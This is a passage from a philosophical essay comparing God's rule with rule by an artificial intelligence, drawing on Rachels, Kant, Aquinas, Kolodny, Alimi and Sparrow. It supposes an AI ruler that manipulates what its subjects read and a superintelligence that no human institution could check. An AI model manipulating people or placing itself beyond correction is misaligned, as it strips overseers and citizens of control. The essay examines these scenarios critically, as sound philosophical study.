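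As Qutb could point out, every legal system has interpreters, including the democracies he rejected. But citizens of a democracy can amend a statute if they dislike how judges interpret it. Nobody can amend God's law, so whoever has the final word on its meaning has more power than an ordinary judge. The claim that God alone is king is therefore a good reason to refuse a human lord, which is how Gideon and Milton used it, but a poor reason to accept being governed by anyone who says he is only carrying out God's orders.

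### Would a machine leave its subjects equal?

An artificial ruler could in principle satisfy part of this argument. It would not be human, so people could live under it without any of them being king. It would also have an advantage over the God of Abou El Fadl's story, because it could answer people's questions directly. The shopkeeper could ask it whether her late-payment fee was lawful and get an answer in her own language, without a scholar or judge in between.

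The machine's decisions would depend on the people who built and ran it. Engineers who could rewrite the machine's aims would be in a stronger position than any priesthood, since priests claimed only to know God's will, not to decide it. If the machine allocated hospital beds and six people knew how to move a relative up the list, those six would be privileged in the way a nobility is, even if they were all scrupulous and had never used the method.

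For the machine's subjects to be equal, its makers and operators would have to live under its rules like everyone else, with no hidden instructions, exemptions or private means of changing its decisions. None of them could be its official interpreter. Wealthy subjects could not buy a more favourable version of it or get their cases decided first. Outsiders would need a way to confirm all this, since an operator with secret control would have reason to deny it.

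Removing the human controllers would not be enough to make people equal, because the machine might appoint its own overseers. It could give some citizens authority over others, or rank everyone by usefulness and house them accordingly. A believer can hope that God does neither, although Calvin's God chooses only some people as heirs. An artificial ruler would have to be its subjects' only ruler and also treat them as equals.

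Current AI systems fall far short of these conditions. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved, describes AI as made by human minds, trained on human material, sustained by human labour and, like any tool, an extension of human power. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes Francis's successor, Leo XIV, warning that AI tends to amplify the power of those who already have money, expertise and access to data. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceded at the launch of Leo's encyclical that incentives in the industry can conflict with doing the right thing. An AI ruler built in these circumstances would probably leave some people above others, whatever its makers intended.

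The machine's makers stand above everyone else as long as they can correct it, but if they give up that ability, nobody can repair a dangerous fault. A public body in which all citizens had an equal vote could hold the power to correct it instead. But then the citizens' equality would come from the vote, which they could have had without the machine.

Locke's questions to Filmer also apply to an artificial ruler. No grant from God names one, and the rightful heir would be harder to identify than among Adam's descendants. Engineers can make many identical copies of a system and then train them differently, so several machines might have equally good claims to succeed the original, and rival companies could each insist that theirs was the rightful heir.

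Even a machine that met every condition would not gain a right to rule by making people equal. An invader from another planet would also leave no human being above another, and nobody would think this gave it a right to rule the earth. In the biblical argument, God already has the right to rule, and his subjects are equal because he does not share it. A defender of the machine has to base its right to rule on something other than equality, and can then present equality as one benefit of its rule.

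### The machine as an idol

After refusing to be king and telling the Israelites that only God could rule them, Gideon asked them for gold earrings from their plunder. He made the earrings into an ephod, an object connected with priestly worship, and set it up in his town, where the Israelites came to worship it.

The Vatican raises a similar objection to artificial intelligence in *Antiqua et nova*. The document says that some people hope for systems with superhuman abilities, and that some turn to AI for the meaning and fulfilment that only God can give. It calls putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the older idols, which according to the psalm had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or at least seem to. It also says that those who worship AI really worship humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work".

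Any Christian, Jew or Muslim would find this objection to worshipping machines hard to reject. It is less clear whether it also applies to obeying them. Drivers obey traffic lights, which are artefacts, without committing idolatry. The objection seems to apply when people treat a machine's command as right simply because the machine issued it, or put the machine above every law by which they might judge it. Milton made a similar point about absolute kings. A citizen would not be treating a machine as a god if she followed its tax rules because her parliament had adopted them, and wrote to the newspapers when she thought them unfair.

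The Vatican also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says a man is better than the objects he worships because he has life and they never did. This may be true, but it doesn't show that he is a better judge of water policy than a machine, and a defender of an artificial ruler need only claim that the machine is more competent. The biblical objection doesn't depend on the machine being inferior. The golden calf would have been an idol even if it had given excellent advice, because the Israelites had made it and God had not told them to obey it.

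The phrase about enslavement to one's own work can also be useful to readers who don't believe in God. A school that sets examination targets to improve its teaching may find after ten years that its teachers work mainly to meet the targets, and that nobody remembers the school can drop them. People can likewise forget that a machine's authority came from their own decision to follow it. The Vatican insists that only human beings can be morally responsible, and quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev's remark that it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine. If a machine flooded a valley and officials said only that the machine had decided to do it, the villagers would have no one to hold to account.

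*Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Leo XIV (2026), begins with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city that people build together. Religion News Service reports that Leo wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means preventing it from dominating humanity, and that he warns that small groups could use it to shape information and influence elections. He also holds that human dignity does not depend on ability. If so, being less able than a machine would not lower anyone's standing.

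*Antiqua et nova* warns that everyone might bow to an artefact, and Leo warns that a few people might use one to rule the rest. Both could happen at once. In *Paradise Lost*, the man who makes himself lord over his brothers later builds the tower of Babel, so the same ambition leads to both tyranny and the challenge to God. If people came to revere an artificial ruler, its operators would benefit greatly from encouraging that reverence, because subjects who thought it impious to question the machine would be unlikely to ask who had changed its instructions.

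## Obedience to God, moral autonomy and inferior standing

Gideon's ephod was an idol because people gave it the worship they owed to God. In *God and Human Attitudes* (1971), the American philosopher James Rachels argued that nobody could owe such worship to anything, because a worshipper promises a kind of obedience that no moral agent may promise to anyone. If he was right, believers ought not to have obeyed God in that way, so their obedience is a poor precedent for obeying a machine.

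### Rachels's argument against worship

Rachels regards worship as the acceptance of a role. *God and Moral Autonomy*, his 1997 revision of the argument, compares a church service to the investiture of an English prince, who kneels before the queen and swears to be her liege man, and whose duties continue long after the ceremony. Someone who sings a hymn similarly accepts the role of God's child, which takes precedence over all her other roles.

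Rachels adds that "God" is a title, like "president of the United States", not a name, like "Richard Nixon". Anyone who calls a being God grants it an unlimited claim on her obedience, just as anyone who called Nixon president granted that he could veto bills. In Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham builds the altar and ties the boy up before God stops him. Rachels thinks Abraham could not have refused and still regarded the speaker as God.

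With one assumption made explicit, the argument runs:

1. If any being is God, it is a fitting object of worship.
2. Whoever worships a being gives up acting as an autonomous moral agent.
3. Nothing is a fitting object of an attitude that nobody should ever take.
4. Nobody should ever give up acting as an autonomous moral agent.
5. So no being is God.

Moral autonomy here means acting on one's own judgment of what is right. Rachels accepts that people may take moral advice, and even follow it blindly when they lack the time or experience to judge for themselves. But he objects to a policy of following someone's directions whatever they are. He thinks this objection applies even if God commands only that people live by their own consciences, because the worshipper would still be committed to giving up her judgment if God required it.

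The second step is open to doubt, and some of the evidence against it comes from Genesis. When God plans to destroy Sodom, Abraham persuades him to spare the city if it contains fifty righteous men, then bargains him down to forty-five and eventually to ten. Rachels points out that Abraham seems embarrassed, calling himself "but dust and ashes". However, God agrees to every reduction and never rebukes him, so the story may equally suggest that a good worshipper argues with God.

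Rachels also considers what he calls the Augustinian view, that sin has corrupted our consciences and we should therefore trust God instead. He finds this inconsistent, because a person who decides to trust God has made at least one moral judgment of her own, that whatever God requires is right. She has, but that may be the only judgment she needs to get right. A man who knows that he judges badly after three drinks can sensibly hand his car keys to a friend at the start of the evening. Unlike the worshipper, though, he gives up only the decision whether to drive, and only until morning.

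### When conscience and a command collide

Abraham's predicament involves three claims that cannot all be true:

- God has commanded Abraham to kill Isaac.
- It would be wrong for Abraham to kill Isaac.
- God never commands anything wrong.

Abraham behaves as if the second claim were false. The American philosopher Philip Quinn replied to Rachels in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975) that the argument is unsound and that the puzzle behind it can be solved by rejecting the first claim. In Quinn's view, a perfectly good God never commands what conscience rightly forbids, so a believer who is sure that an act is wrong has good evidence that God did not command it. She can promise to obey all God's commands and still refuse to do what she firmly believes is wicked. In the same way, a bank clerk who has promised to pay every genuine cheque keeps his promise when he refuses a forgery.

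Immanuel Kant had given Abraham the same advice in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). He thought Abraham should have told the voice that he was quite certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's.

Rachels anticipated this. He says that we must check whether a being is good before we call it God, and that doing so requires judging its commands. He takes this as an objection to anyone who defers to God, but Quinn can accept it as a premise. They then disagree only about whether someone who checks commands in this way obeys unconditionally. Rachels could say that her obedience is in effect conditional. Quinn can answer that her condition applies only to believing that God has spoken, and that once she believes it, she obeys him unconditionally.

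Quinn's solution leaves open how a believer could know that a command is God's. Conscience can rule out wicked commands, but not a harmless one that someone may have made up, such as a stranger's claim that God wants everyone to fast on Fridays. The word "rightly" is also a problem because conscience can be mistaken, and the more a person trusts his conscience, the less God can correct it. If God had told a Roman landowner to free his slaves, the landowner might sincerely have thought it wrong to rob his children of their inheritance, and concluded that a demon was impersonating God.

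Frederick Choo resolves the conflict the other way, according to Colin Ruloff's *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God* (2025). Choo argues that because God knows every moral truth and can create new obligations, a believer who hears a divine command that contradicts one of her moral beliefs ought to change the belief. He compares this to deferring to experts and officials, which takes away nobody's autonomy. Ruloff replies that such deference always has conditions. A patient can ask his doctor why he should stop smoking, and a defendant can ask the judge to justify the sentence, but on Rachels's account a worshipper may not ask God to justify anything.

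The comparison with Jones is less helpful than Ruloff supposes, because Jones will go to prison whether or not the explanation satisfies him. He keeps his moral autonomy because he can still believe his sentence is unjust, and say so, while serving it. If the judge ordered him to do something he thought wicked, such as testifying falsely against a friend, he would need to be able to refuse, even if the judge explained the order.

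Choo also argues that the believer exercises her autonomy when she decides that God deserves her submission. Ruloff rightly considers this irrelevant. The decision to submit can be autonomous even if the obedience that follows is not, just as someone can think carefully before taking a sleeping pill but not an hour later, when she is asleep.

### Kant's kingdom of ends

Rachels opens his article with Kant's remark that kneeling, even to show reverence for heavenly things, is "contrary to human dignity". Kant nevertheless believed that God could be our ruler, and the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) explains how. It describes a kingdom of ends, an ideal community of rational beings under common laws. Ordinary members make these laws and are subject to them, while the head also makes them but is not subject to anyone else's will. Kant adds that only a completely independent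 being, with no needs and with power equal to its will, could be the head. Such a being resembles Augustine's God, who needs nothing from his servants.

Kant's solution depends on the head and the members making the same law:

1. The moral law is the law that every rational will gives itself.
2. God's will is perfectly rational, and no need or temptation pulls it in another direction.
3. So God wills exactly what the moral law requires.
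4. So someone who does what God wills is following a law that her own reason also gives her.
5. So God's rule does not subject her to a foreign will.

God and humans follow the same moral law, but only humans experience it as a command, because we are often tempted to break it. Similarly, a native speaker and a student of French follow the same grammar, but only the student experiences it as a list of rules. Because humans can be tempted, Kant says that the members of the kingdom of ends have duties and its head, God, has none.

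Kant answers Rachels more thoroughly than Quinn does. Quinn's believer may have to choose between her conscience and what seems to be a command from God, while for Kant her reason is already the test of what God wills. Kant says that we must compare even Christ, "the Holy One of the Gospel", with our own idea of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy.

But Kant's solution gives God hardly any practical authority. God judges human conduct and can make happiness match virtue, but he adds no laws of his own. In his lectures on ethics, Kant said that God is no more the author of the moral law than he is of the fact that a triangle has three corners. Such a God could not create a duty to leave a harmless fruit on its tree, or to rest on the seventh day instead of the sixth. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant called it a delusion to think that people can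 please God by anything except living well. A Jew who avoids pork because God told her ancestors to would find no place for much of her religion in Kant's account.

### A God in plain view

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that even this God could damage morality if we knew him as surely as we know what we can prove or see. God and eternity would always be before our eyes in their terrible majesty. People would do what the moral law commands, but most would do so from fear, a few from hope, and none from duty. Human conduct would resemble a puppet show, in which the figures gesture well but have no life in them. Kant concludes that we should revere God's wisdom as much for the knowledge it has denied us as for the knowledge it has granted.

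Kant argues that a visible God would be like a policeman at every unattended stall. A farmer who sells eggs from such a stall relies on passers-by to put money in a tin. If he posts a policeman beside the tin, he will probably collect more money, but he will learn nothing about his neighbours' honesty.

He overstates his case when he says that nobody would act from duty. A woman who has always paid for her eggs may go on paying for the same reason as before and hardly notice the policeman. He may also overestimate the effect of majesty on conduct, since the Israelites heard God's voice from the fire at Sinai and were worshipping a golden calf within weeks. But it is plausible that people who are certain that someone always sees and punishes their wrongdoing have little occasion to find out what they would do otherwise. A child who grew up this way might never learn to act from any motive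 but fear.

### Rule without competition

Someone can keep her own judgment and still have a lower standing than another person. Rachels thinks that worship also involves this lower standing. Two people can love or respect each other, he says, but they cannot worship each other unless one of them is mistaken about his own status, because a worshipper assumes he is inferior. Rachels models this inferiority on ranks in a social system, such as prince and queen. Theologians in the classical tradition can reply that God has no rank in any system we belong to.

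Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, supplied the basis for this reply in the *Summa Theologiae*, where he asks how human beings can have free will if God moves the will. He answers that God is the first cause of all action, natural and voluntary, and works in each thing according to its nature. An act of will is therefore still voluntary when God moves the will, just as the action of a natural cause is still natural when God moves it. In this way God causes a free act to be free. Aquinas adds that a free agent need not be the first cause of its own movement.

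Simon Hewitt (2024), in *Liberating God*, applies this to the book of Exodus, in which both God and Moses free the Israelites from Egypt. If Moses were merely God's employee, God would have freed them only indirectly, as the board of Marks and Spencer bakes doughnuts by employing people to bake them. Hewitt thinks that God and Moses each did the whole of it. Two human beings cannot do this, because if one does something entirely alone, the other has not done it. But God is not a second agent on the same level as Moses, so what one does leaves no less for the other to do. The American theologian Kathryn Tanner made this lack of competition the theme of *God and Creation in Christian Theology* (1988). On her account, creatures do not lose power when God acts in them, because he is the source of whatever power they have.

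If this is right, God takes nothing from people by ruling them, whereas a king who takes over the courts leaves the judges with less to decide. Hewitt uses the point to answer Karl Marx, who thought that people project their own abilities onto God and then wait for him to rescue them. Hewitt agrees that people often do this, but he thinks the being they imagine is an idol. He quotes Herbert McCabe, an English Dominican, who contrasts the creator with "gods" that are parts of history and keep people dependent. Because the creator is not a god of this kind, McCabe says, history is left in human hands.

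Critics may suspect that talk of different levels only names the difficulty without resolving it, but a comparison with authorship shows that the idea at least makes sense. Shakespeare is wholly responsible for Duncan's murder, Macbeth is wholly responsible for it within the play, and nobody divides the blame between them. But the comparison is hardly reassuring, because a ruler who does not compete with his subjects might still treat them badly. Macbeth has no standing against Shakespeare at all, and it would be strange for Shakespeare to punish him for the murder.

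### Can a God who is not an agent give orders?

Some philosophers conclude that the God of Aquinas is not an agent in the usual sense. John Bishop (2021), in *On the Significance of Assumptions about Divine Goodness and Divine Ontology*, adopts Brian Davies's reading of Aquinas, on which God is not "an" agent at all. Ken Perszyk, in *Motivating the Search for Alternatives to Personal OmniGod Theism*, likewise argues that a consistent classical theist must deny that God is literally a person, or a very powerful cause alongside other causes. He says believers may still speak of God in personal terms, so long as they don't mistake this for a description of what God is.

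Both writers are concerned with the problem of evil. Perszyk argues that if God were a person in the ordinary moral sense, it would be fair to put him on trial for the horrors of the world. Since that would be blasphemy, Perszyk concludes, we should give up the idea that God is such a person. But a being that cannot be put on trial may also be unable to judge or command others. To give an order, someone has to address other people, intend them to obey, and hold them responsible if they do not. If God does none of these things, he has no practical authority. Swan's covenant and Hadsell's account of God as a parent would fail too, since both require God to take on commitments to particular people.

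Aquinas answers that God makes natural law known by planting it in human minds, so that God would command us through our own reason. Rachels objects to a similar view, arguing that a God who spoke through our consciences would be tricking us, because we would seem to govern ourselves while he manipulated our thoughts from outside. Aquinas could reply that God is not outside us, and Hewitt quotes Augustine's remark that God is "more inward to me than my most inward part". But Rachels also points out that if conscience tells us what is right, we could have discovered it without supposing that God was informing us. Aquinas would then be in the same position as Kant, for whom God's command adds nothing to what reason already requires.

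A believer might say instead that God commands through prophets. If Moses' freeing of the slaves was God's act, perhaps Moses' orders were God's too. But on Aquinas's account, God is also the first cause of the breath with which Pharaoh gives his orders, so the believer needs some other way to tell which orders are God's. She might look for a miracle or consider whether what Moses says is good, but if she relies on its goodness, she is using her own judgment again.

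Classical theists usually say that a word like "command" applies to God by analogy, as "healthy" applies to food as well as to people. If they are right, divine sovereignty is harder to defend, because each difference between God and a human ruler removes a reason to think God's rule degrading but also a reason to call it rule.

### Standing beneath another individual

Kolodny's account of inferiority gives another way to ask whether God's rule degrades anyone. Kolodny (2023) argues that objections to paternalism and corruption, and the case for democracy, depend on each person's claim not to have anyone stand above her. He restricts the complaint to natural individuals, but this does not settle whether it can apply to machines. When he repeats the restriction in a reply to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025), he is contrasting individuals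 with collectives and "artificial persons", such as states and companies, rather than with computers.

Pettit reports that Kolodny excludes collectives from the things a person can be inferior to, because ranking a person below a collective would be a kind of category mistake. The state can still put people in an inferior position, because the officials who make its decisions are other human beings.

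Pettit's comparison also shows how much subordination depends on attitudes. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were wholly well disposed towards her and regretted his power, she would no longer be his subordinate in Kolodny's sense, though she would still be exposed to domination. She could also end the subordination herself by treating his power with indifference or defiance. Pettit draws the uncomfortable conclusion that people in Nora's position would then be partly to blame for their own inferiority. Kolodny does allow other remedies, since he considers an inequality of power less objectionable, or unobjectionable, if it is brief, narrow in scope or easy to escape, or if the parties are equals in some deeper respect.

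Neither account mentions God, but Kolodny's can be extended to him. On the classical view, God is not one individual among others, and Hewitt warns that even placing him at the far end of a scale is misleading. Calling human beings God's inferiors would then be a category mistake, for roughly the same reason that it is a mistake to call a citizen inferior to a country.

But many believers think that God is literally a person. Perszyk quotes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who calls God "the premier person". A worshipper can stand beneath such a God as one person beneath another, even though God is not a natural individual like a neighbour or an employer. All the signs of subordination that Pettit lists would then be present, since God uses his power and welcomes praise for it, while his subjects fear him and thank him for his mercy. His power is also lasting, broad and hard to escape. Christians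 can add that God became a human being, who in John's gospel does a slave's work by washing his disciples' feet. This is how a superior might refuse to take advantage of his rank, but in the same passage Jesus tells the disciples that they are right to call him Lord.

Defenders of God's rule therefore have to choose between two conceptions of God. If God is a person, he can give orders, but he may also be a superior in the sense that Kolodny finds objectionable. Nobody ranks beneath the God of Aquinas, who is not one agent among others, but it is unclear how such a God could give an order. An argument that relies on the first conception to establish God's authority and on the second to show that his rule makes nobody inferior uses "God" in two different senses.

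### Would a machine leave its subjects' judgment intact?

Rachels's argument does not rule out an artificial ruler, because nobody would have to worship it. Its engineers could design it to claim only conditional obedience. It could explain its decisions, hear appeals, and excuse people who refused on grounds of conscience, as some states have excused pacifists from fighting. Good human governments do these things, and nothing in the idea of a machine rules them out, although firms that run their warehouses by software evidently do not always consider appeals worth the expense.

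Quinn's solution would not help the machine's subjects. A believer who hears a wicked command can conclude that it did not come from God, because God is good by definition. But if a machine orders a town to hand over its refugees, the townspeople can check the records and confirm that the order is authentic. They then have to conclude that the machine is mistaken or bad, and that its other orders deserve more suspicion.

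Kant's solution does not work for a machine either. The head of his kingdom of ends must have no needs, whereas a machine needs electricity, and nobody has shown that any machine's will necessarily agrees with the moral law. If a machine had a rational will, it would be an ordinary member of the kingdom, bound by the same law as everyone else. A wise machine might issue many decrees that its subjects could rationally accept as laws for everybody, but they would be as entitled as the machine to judge whether each decree met that test.

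The machine would also compete with its subjects in a way that Aquinas's God does not, because every decision it makes is one that somebody else no longer makes. If it decides where the new hospital goes, for example, it takes that decision away from the council. This need not be much of a loss, since most people would happily let a machine time the traffic lights, and a machine that freed them from drudgery could leave them with more to decide in other parts of their lives.

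A ruling machine could try to avoid the appearance of competition with its subjects by arranging what they read and whom they met, so that they chose of their own accord what it wanted. Rachels's complaint about a God who manipulates our thoughts from outside would then apply exactly. Aquinas can say that God makes a free choice free because God gives the will its existence. A machine would only be influencing a will that already existed, as an advertiser does, and the more effectively it did this, the less the choice would belong to the person making it. To respect its subjects' judgment, a machine would have to give its orders openly and accept that some people would disagree.

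If an artificial ruler gave its orders openly, Kant's worry would return that people who plainly see their ruler will obey from fear rather than duty. Believers can doubt whether God exists, or whether he will punish them soon, and this leaves them room to act from duty. Nobody would doubt that an artificial ruler existed, or that it could record a theft from an egg stall. It might decide not to watch the stalls, but this would restore the conditions Kant wanted only if its subjects believed that it wasn't watching, which they could hardly confirm. It would help more if the ruler rarely punished people. If it saw every theft but left the matter to the farmer and his neighbours, people could still be honest for their own reasons.

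### Could people be inferior to a machine?

Kolodny remarks that a solitary hermit has no master. Suppose a machine moves onto the hermit's island, tells him when to fish and sleep, and locks him in his hut if he disobeys. If only another natural individual can be his superior, he still has no master, which is hard to believe.

A defender of this result could say that the hermit has suffered a different wrong. He has lost his freedom of movement and may be dominated, but he hasn't lost rank to the machine, because the machine doesn't compete for rank. It may not want deference or enjoy being obeyed. It may also be hard to say which individual he would be inferior to. If the ruler ran as ten thousand copies, with a different one answering each citizen, it might be more like a civil service than a king, and Kolodny's point about collectives might then apply.

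But his reason for excluding collectives may not apply to every machine. A company can speak only through its staff, whereas an artificial ruler might speak for itself with a single voice, remember each subject's past offences, and expect an apology. People could fear its displeasure and thank it for its leniency, and Kolodny counts both as ways in which a weaker party submits to a stronger one. Pettit also reports Kolodny's suggestion that our dislike of inferiority descends from the pecking orders of other social animals. If so, anything that behaves like a higher-ranking member of the group may provoke that dislike, even if it is a machine.

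The design of the machine therefore matters. Engineers could give it no name or face, have it announce decisions impersonally, and never let it accept thanks. They could also confine it to a few subjects and allow people to leave its jurisdiction. Such a ruler might not be anyone's superior. Making it polite or having it consult its subjects would not be enough. Kolodny observes that a learned slave may be well worth listening to and still be socially inferior, and a machine could regularly ask for citizens' opinions and still overrule them.

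## Whether a benevolent ruler whom no one can check still dominates

A machine that asks citizens for their opinions and then overrules them may do so for their own good, but they still can't stop it. People under an almighty God are in the same position. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote in *God and the State* (1871), "If God is, man is a slave". He added that people can and must be free, and concluded that there is no God.

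This is a poor proof, because "people must be free" is a claim about how things ought to be. An innocent prisoner ought to be free but may still be in his cell. But Bakunin also held that a master remains a master however liberal he tries to be, and that a God who loved human liberty could therefore serve it only by ceasing to exist. Anyone who hopes for a benevolent ruler, divine or artificial, needs to answer this second objection.

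### Job's complaint

Toni Alimi, who found a kind but unaccountable master in Augustine's theology, turned the charge into a more careful argument in his 2025 article on divine domination:

1. The relationship between God and human beings is one of domination.
2. Relationships of domination are unjust.
3. So the relationship between God and human beings is unjust.

He addresses it to classical theists who think of God as a person with a will. It may not apply to theists who deny that God has a will, since domination is commonly thought to require one.

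Alimi takes the complaint from the Book of Job. Job is a blameless man with ten children and great wealth. God lets Satan kill the children, destroy the property and cover Job in painful sores because of a bet that Job never hears about. His friends suppose that God is punishing him. Job replies that, if so, he learned of the charge only while serving the sentence, and he would have to appeal to his accuser. A defendant might at least fight or flee a human official who was both prosecutor and judge. Job can do neither, and no third party exists to hear his appeal.

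God can interfere in Job's life at will, which is domination in Pettit's sense, and Alimi confirms this with three tests, also from Pettit. The first is whether the weaker party can effectively contest what the stronger does, and Job cannot. The second is whether the people involved recognise the relationship for what it is. Alimi observes that God calls Job his slave, and that parents have named their sons Abdullah, Obadiah and Theodoulos, which mean "slave of God" in Arabic, Hebrew and Greek. The third is whether the weaker party can look the stronger in the eye. Job says he can only beg for mercy, even though he is innocent.

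Names such as Abdullah, which means "servant of God", are the weakest evidence that God dominates believers. Believers also call themselves God's children and friends, and parents who choose the name Abdullah are expressing devotion rather than complaining. The test that matters most is whether people can contest the ruler's power. Slaves in Haiti overthrew their masters, reformers in Britain changed the law, and tens of thousands of enslaved Americans fled north on the Underground Railroad. Nobody can overthrow God or bind him by law, and nobody can escape him because he is present everywhere.

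Job's suffering makes him notice his position, but Alimi thinks it would have been the same if he had kept his children and died rich. Job's complaint therefore differs from the problem of evil, which is the question of why a good God allows suffering. Even if a theologian could explain all suffering, the explanation would not show that anyone had a say in it.

### Children and lesser creatures

Believers often say that human beings are God's children and that children benefit from being ruled. Alimi replies that a relationship can be both beneficial and unjust. He imagines a slave-owner in the American South who finds an abandoned black child in the woods, takes her in as his slave and rules her as gently as he can. If he freed her, someone crueller might capture her, so this may be the best life she can hope for, but her slavery is still unjust.

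The man in this example also owns the girl and can sell her, so it is hard to tell how much of the injustice comes from domination. Suppose instead that a woman shipwrecked with an orphaned toddler brings him up alone on an island. She has as much power over him as the slave-owner has over the girl, and nobody supervises her. Few people would call their relationship unjust while the boy is small.

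Alimi has to say that the woman on the island rules the boy unjustly, because he believes parents rule their children justly only where outsiders can restrain them. He cites the stepfather in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, who rapes Celie and then hands her over to a brutal husband. The novel shows how dangerous unchecked parents can be, but it doesn't follow that the woman on the island wrongs the boy. Alimi allows that having children without such safeguards might be right on balance, but he says it would be "morally tragic" because it would still create an injustice.

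Alimi extends this argument to creation. The political philosopher Thom Brooks argues that parents in a democracy need not dominate their children, because citizens jointly control the laws that govern parents. No citizens control God, so Alimi concludes that God could not create human beings without dominating them, and that creating them was at best morally tragic too. A believer might ask who would have been better off if God had not created anyone. The woman on the island could in principle have raised the boy under a court's supervision, but on Alimi's account a human being's only alternative to living under God's domination was not existing.

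Another defence appeals to God's greatness. Scientists shock laboratory rats, infect them with diseases and keep them in isolation. If our higher status permits this, the much greater difference between God and us might permit him to treat us as he likes. Alimi answers with an example adapted from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Humanity's descendants have split into the Eloi, who are gentle, noble and intelligent, and the Morlocks, who are brutish and stupid but can recognise mistreatment and complain about it. Alimi thinks it would be unjust for the Eloi to enslave the Morlocks, and therefore that a difference in status can't justify domination.

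A believer can object that the Eloi and the Morlocks are both creatures, whereas God is not simply a cleverer Eloi. A defender of an artificial ruler cannot make this objection, because the machine is still a finite being, however intelligent it is. Its subjects can also express their complaints at least as clearly as the Morlocks can.

### A goodness that cannot fail

The most natural defence is that God is perfectly good. Republicans worry that a kind master may stop being kind, which a perfectly good God could not do. As Alimi sets out the argument, God is benevolent in every possible situation and benevolence rules out arbitrary interference against a person's interests, so God could never interfere with anyone in that way.

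He rejects it because benevolence towards someone is compatible with acting against her interests. He imagines living with his two children in a place without government. Diane, the stronger child, seizes something scarce that both children need and cannot share. He takes it from her and gives it to Jack, which is against her interests even though he loves her no less. God may do the same on a larger scale, for reasons nobody knows.

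Many philosophers already say this when they discuss the problem of evil. Some hold that God permits suffering for the sake of greater goods, others that humans should not expect to discover his reasons. Alimi points out that the more convincing these answers are, the less any particular person can rely on God's goodness to spare her. The New Testament letter of James warns traders who plan a year's business in another town that they don't know what tomorrow will bring, and that they should say they will go and trade if the Lord wishes.

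Alimi thinks that belief in God's goodness may even make matters worse. A person who is certain that God does no wrong can't in good conscience accuse him of anything, so she can't protest, which is often all the weak can still do. The theologian Marilyn Adams and the philosopher John Roth hold that God leaves room for protest, and Adams thinks that even blasphemy is inevitable for people in horrendous suffering. Alimi replies that such protest doesn't stop God from doing anything.

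According to Alimi, classical theists must then accept either that God's relationship with us is unjust or that domination is not always unjust. If they choose the second, they give up the usual explanation of why even the kindest slavery is wrong. He suggests they could avoid this choice by holding that God might give human beings a power to control his interference. Defenders of this idea would have to explain how God gives this power, who can use it, how they would block him and what would happen if they did, all without making him any less powerful, good or independent. A covenant in which God binds himself to terms is an obvious candidate, but it would have to give the people more than a right to complain.

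### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that once computers gained control, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and that with luck the machines might keep them as pets. Researchers have since tried to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans and well disposed towards them. Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that success would not solve the main problem, because people's freedom would still depend on the AI's permission, as a dog's freedom to roam the house depends on its owner's.

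Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, relies on Pettit's theory, as Alimi does. On that theory, a friendly superintelligence would dominate us because it could interfere in any of our choices and nothing except its own will would make it respect our interests.

He considers the reply that the machine might consult us first and then carry out our decisions, as a civil service carries out a parliament's. He answers that a legitimate government has to be "hostage to reason". It must justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and if they remain unconvinced, they must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so we could not force it to listen to us even if it regularly chose to.

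Perhaps engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree because the machine could harm us if it wanted to. Our freedom would be safe only if the machine were *unable* to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would count as an agent, and he doubts anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours, since nobody could correct it.

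Sparrow expects people under such a machine to behave as cats and dogs do, working to please it in case it turns on them. They would find it harder to make plans because they would always have to wonder how it might react. He says many women and employees will recognise this from living or working with someone who could make trouble for them on a whim. He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do the research at all, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become a machine's pets.

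The comparison with pets makes the machine's subjects sound worse off than the argument shows. Owners buy, breed and neuter their pets, which cannot read or organize. People under a powerful machine could publish newspapers and run their own schools for as long as it let them. The argument requires only that the machine be powerful, and it assumes that no human institution could restrain a superintelligence. If citizens kept an effective means of stopping the machine, they would not be dominated, but the machine would be less powerful than the one that worries Sparrow.

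### The same argument about God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether the argument proves too much. Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, restates it in four lines:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want to be free should want to have no dominator.
3. Anyone who should want to have no dominator should want there to be no friendly superintelligence.
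4. So people should want there to be no friendly superintelligence.

He then replaces the machine with "God" in the third and fourth lines. The result would surprise the many people, including some atheists, who would like there to be a God.

The God of the Book of Job plainly interferes in people's lives in ways they cannot control. To be fair to believers, Luck uses a more philosophical conception from Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion. Swinburne's God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. His goodness follows from his knowledge and freedom, because he knows what is best and no irrational influence pulls him away from it. Luck doesn't assume that God has ever intervened in the world, only that he could.

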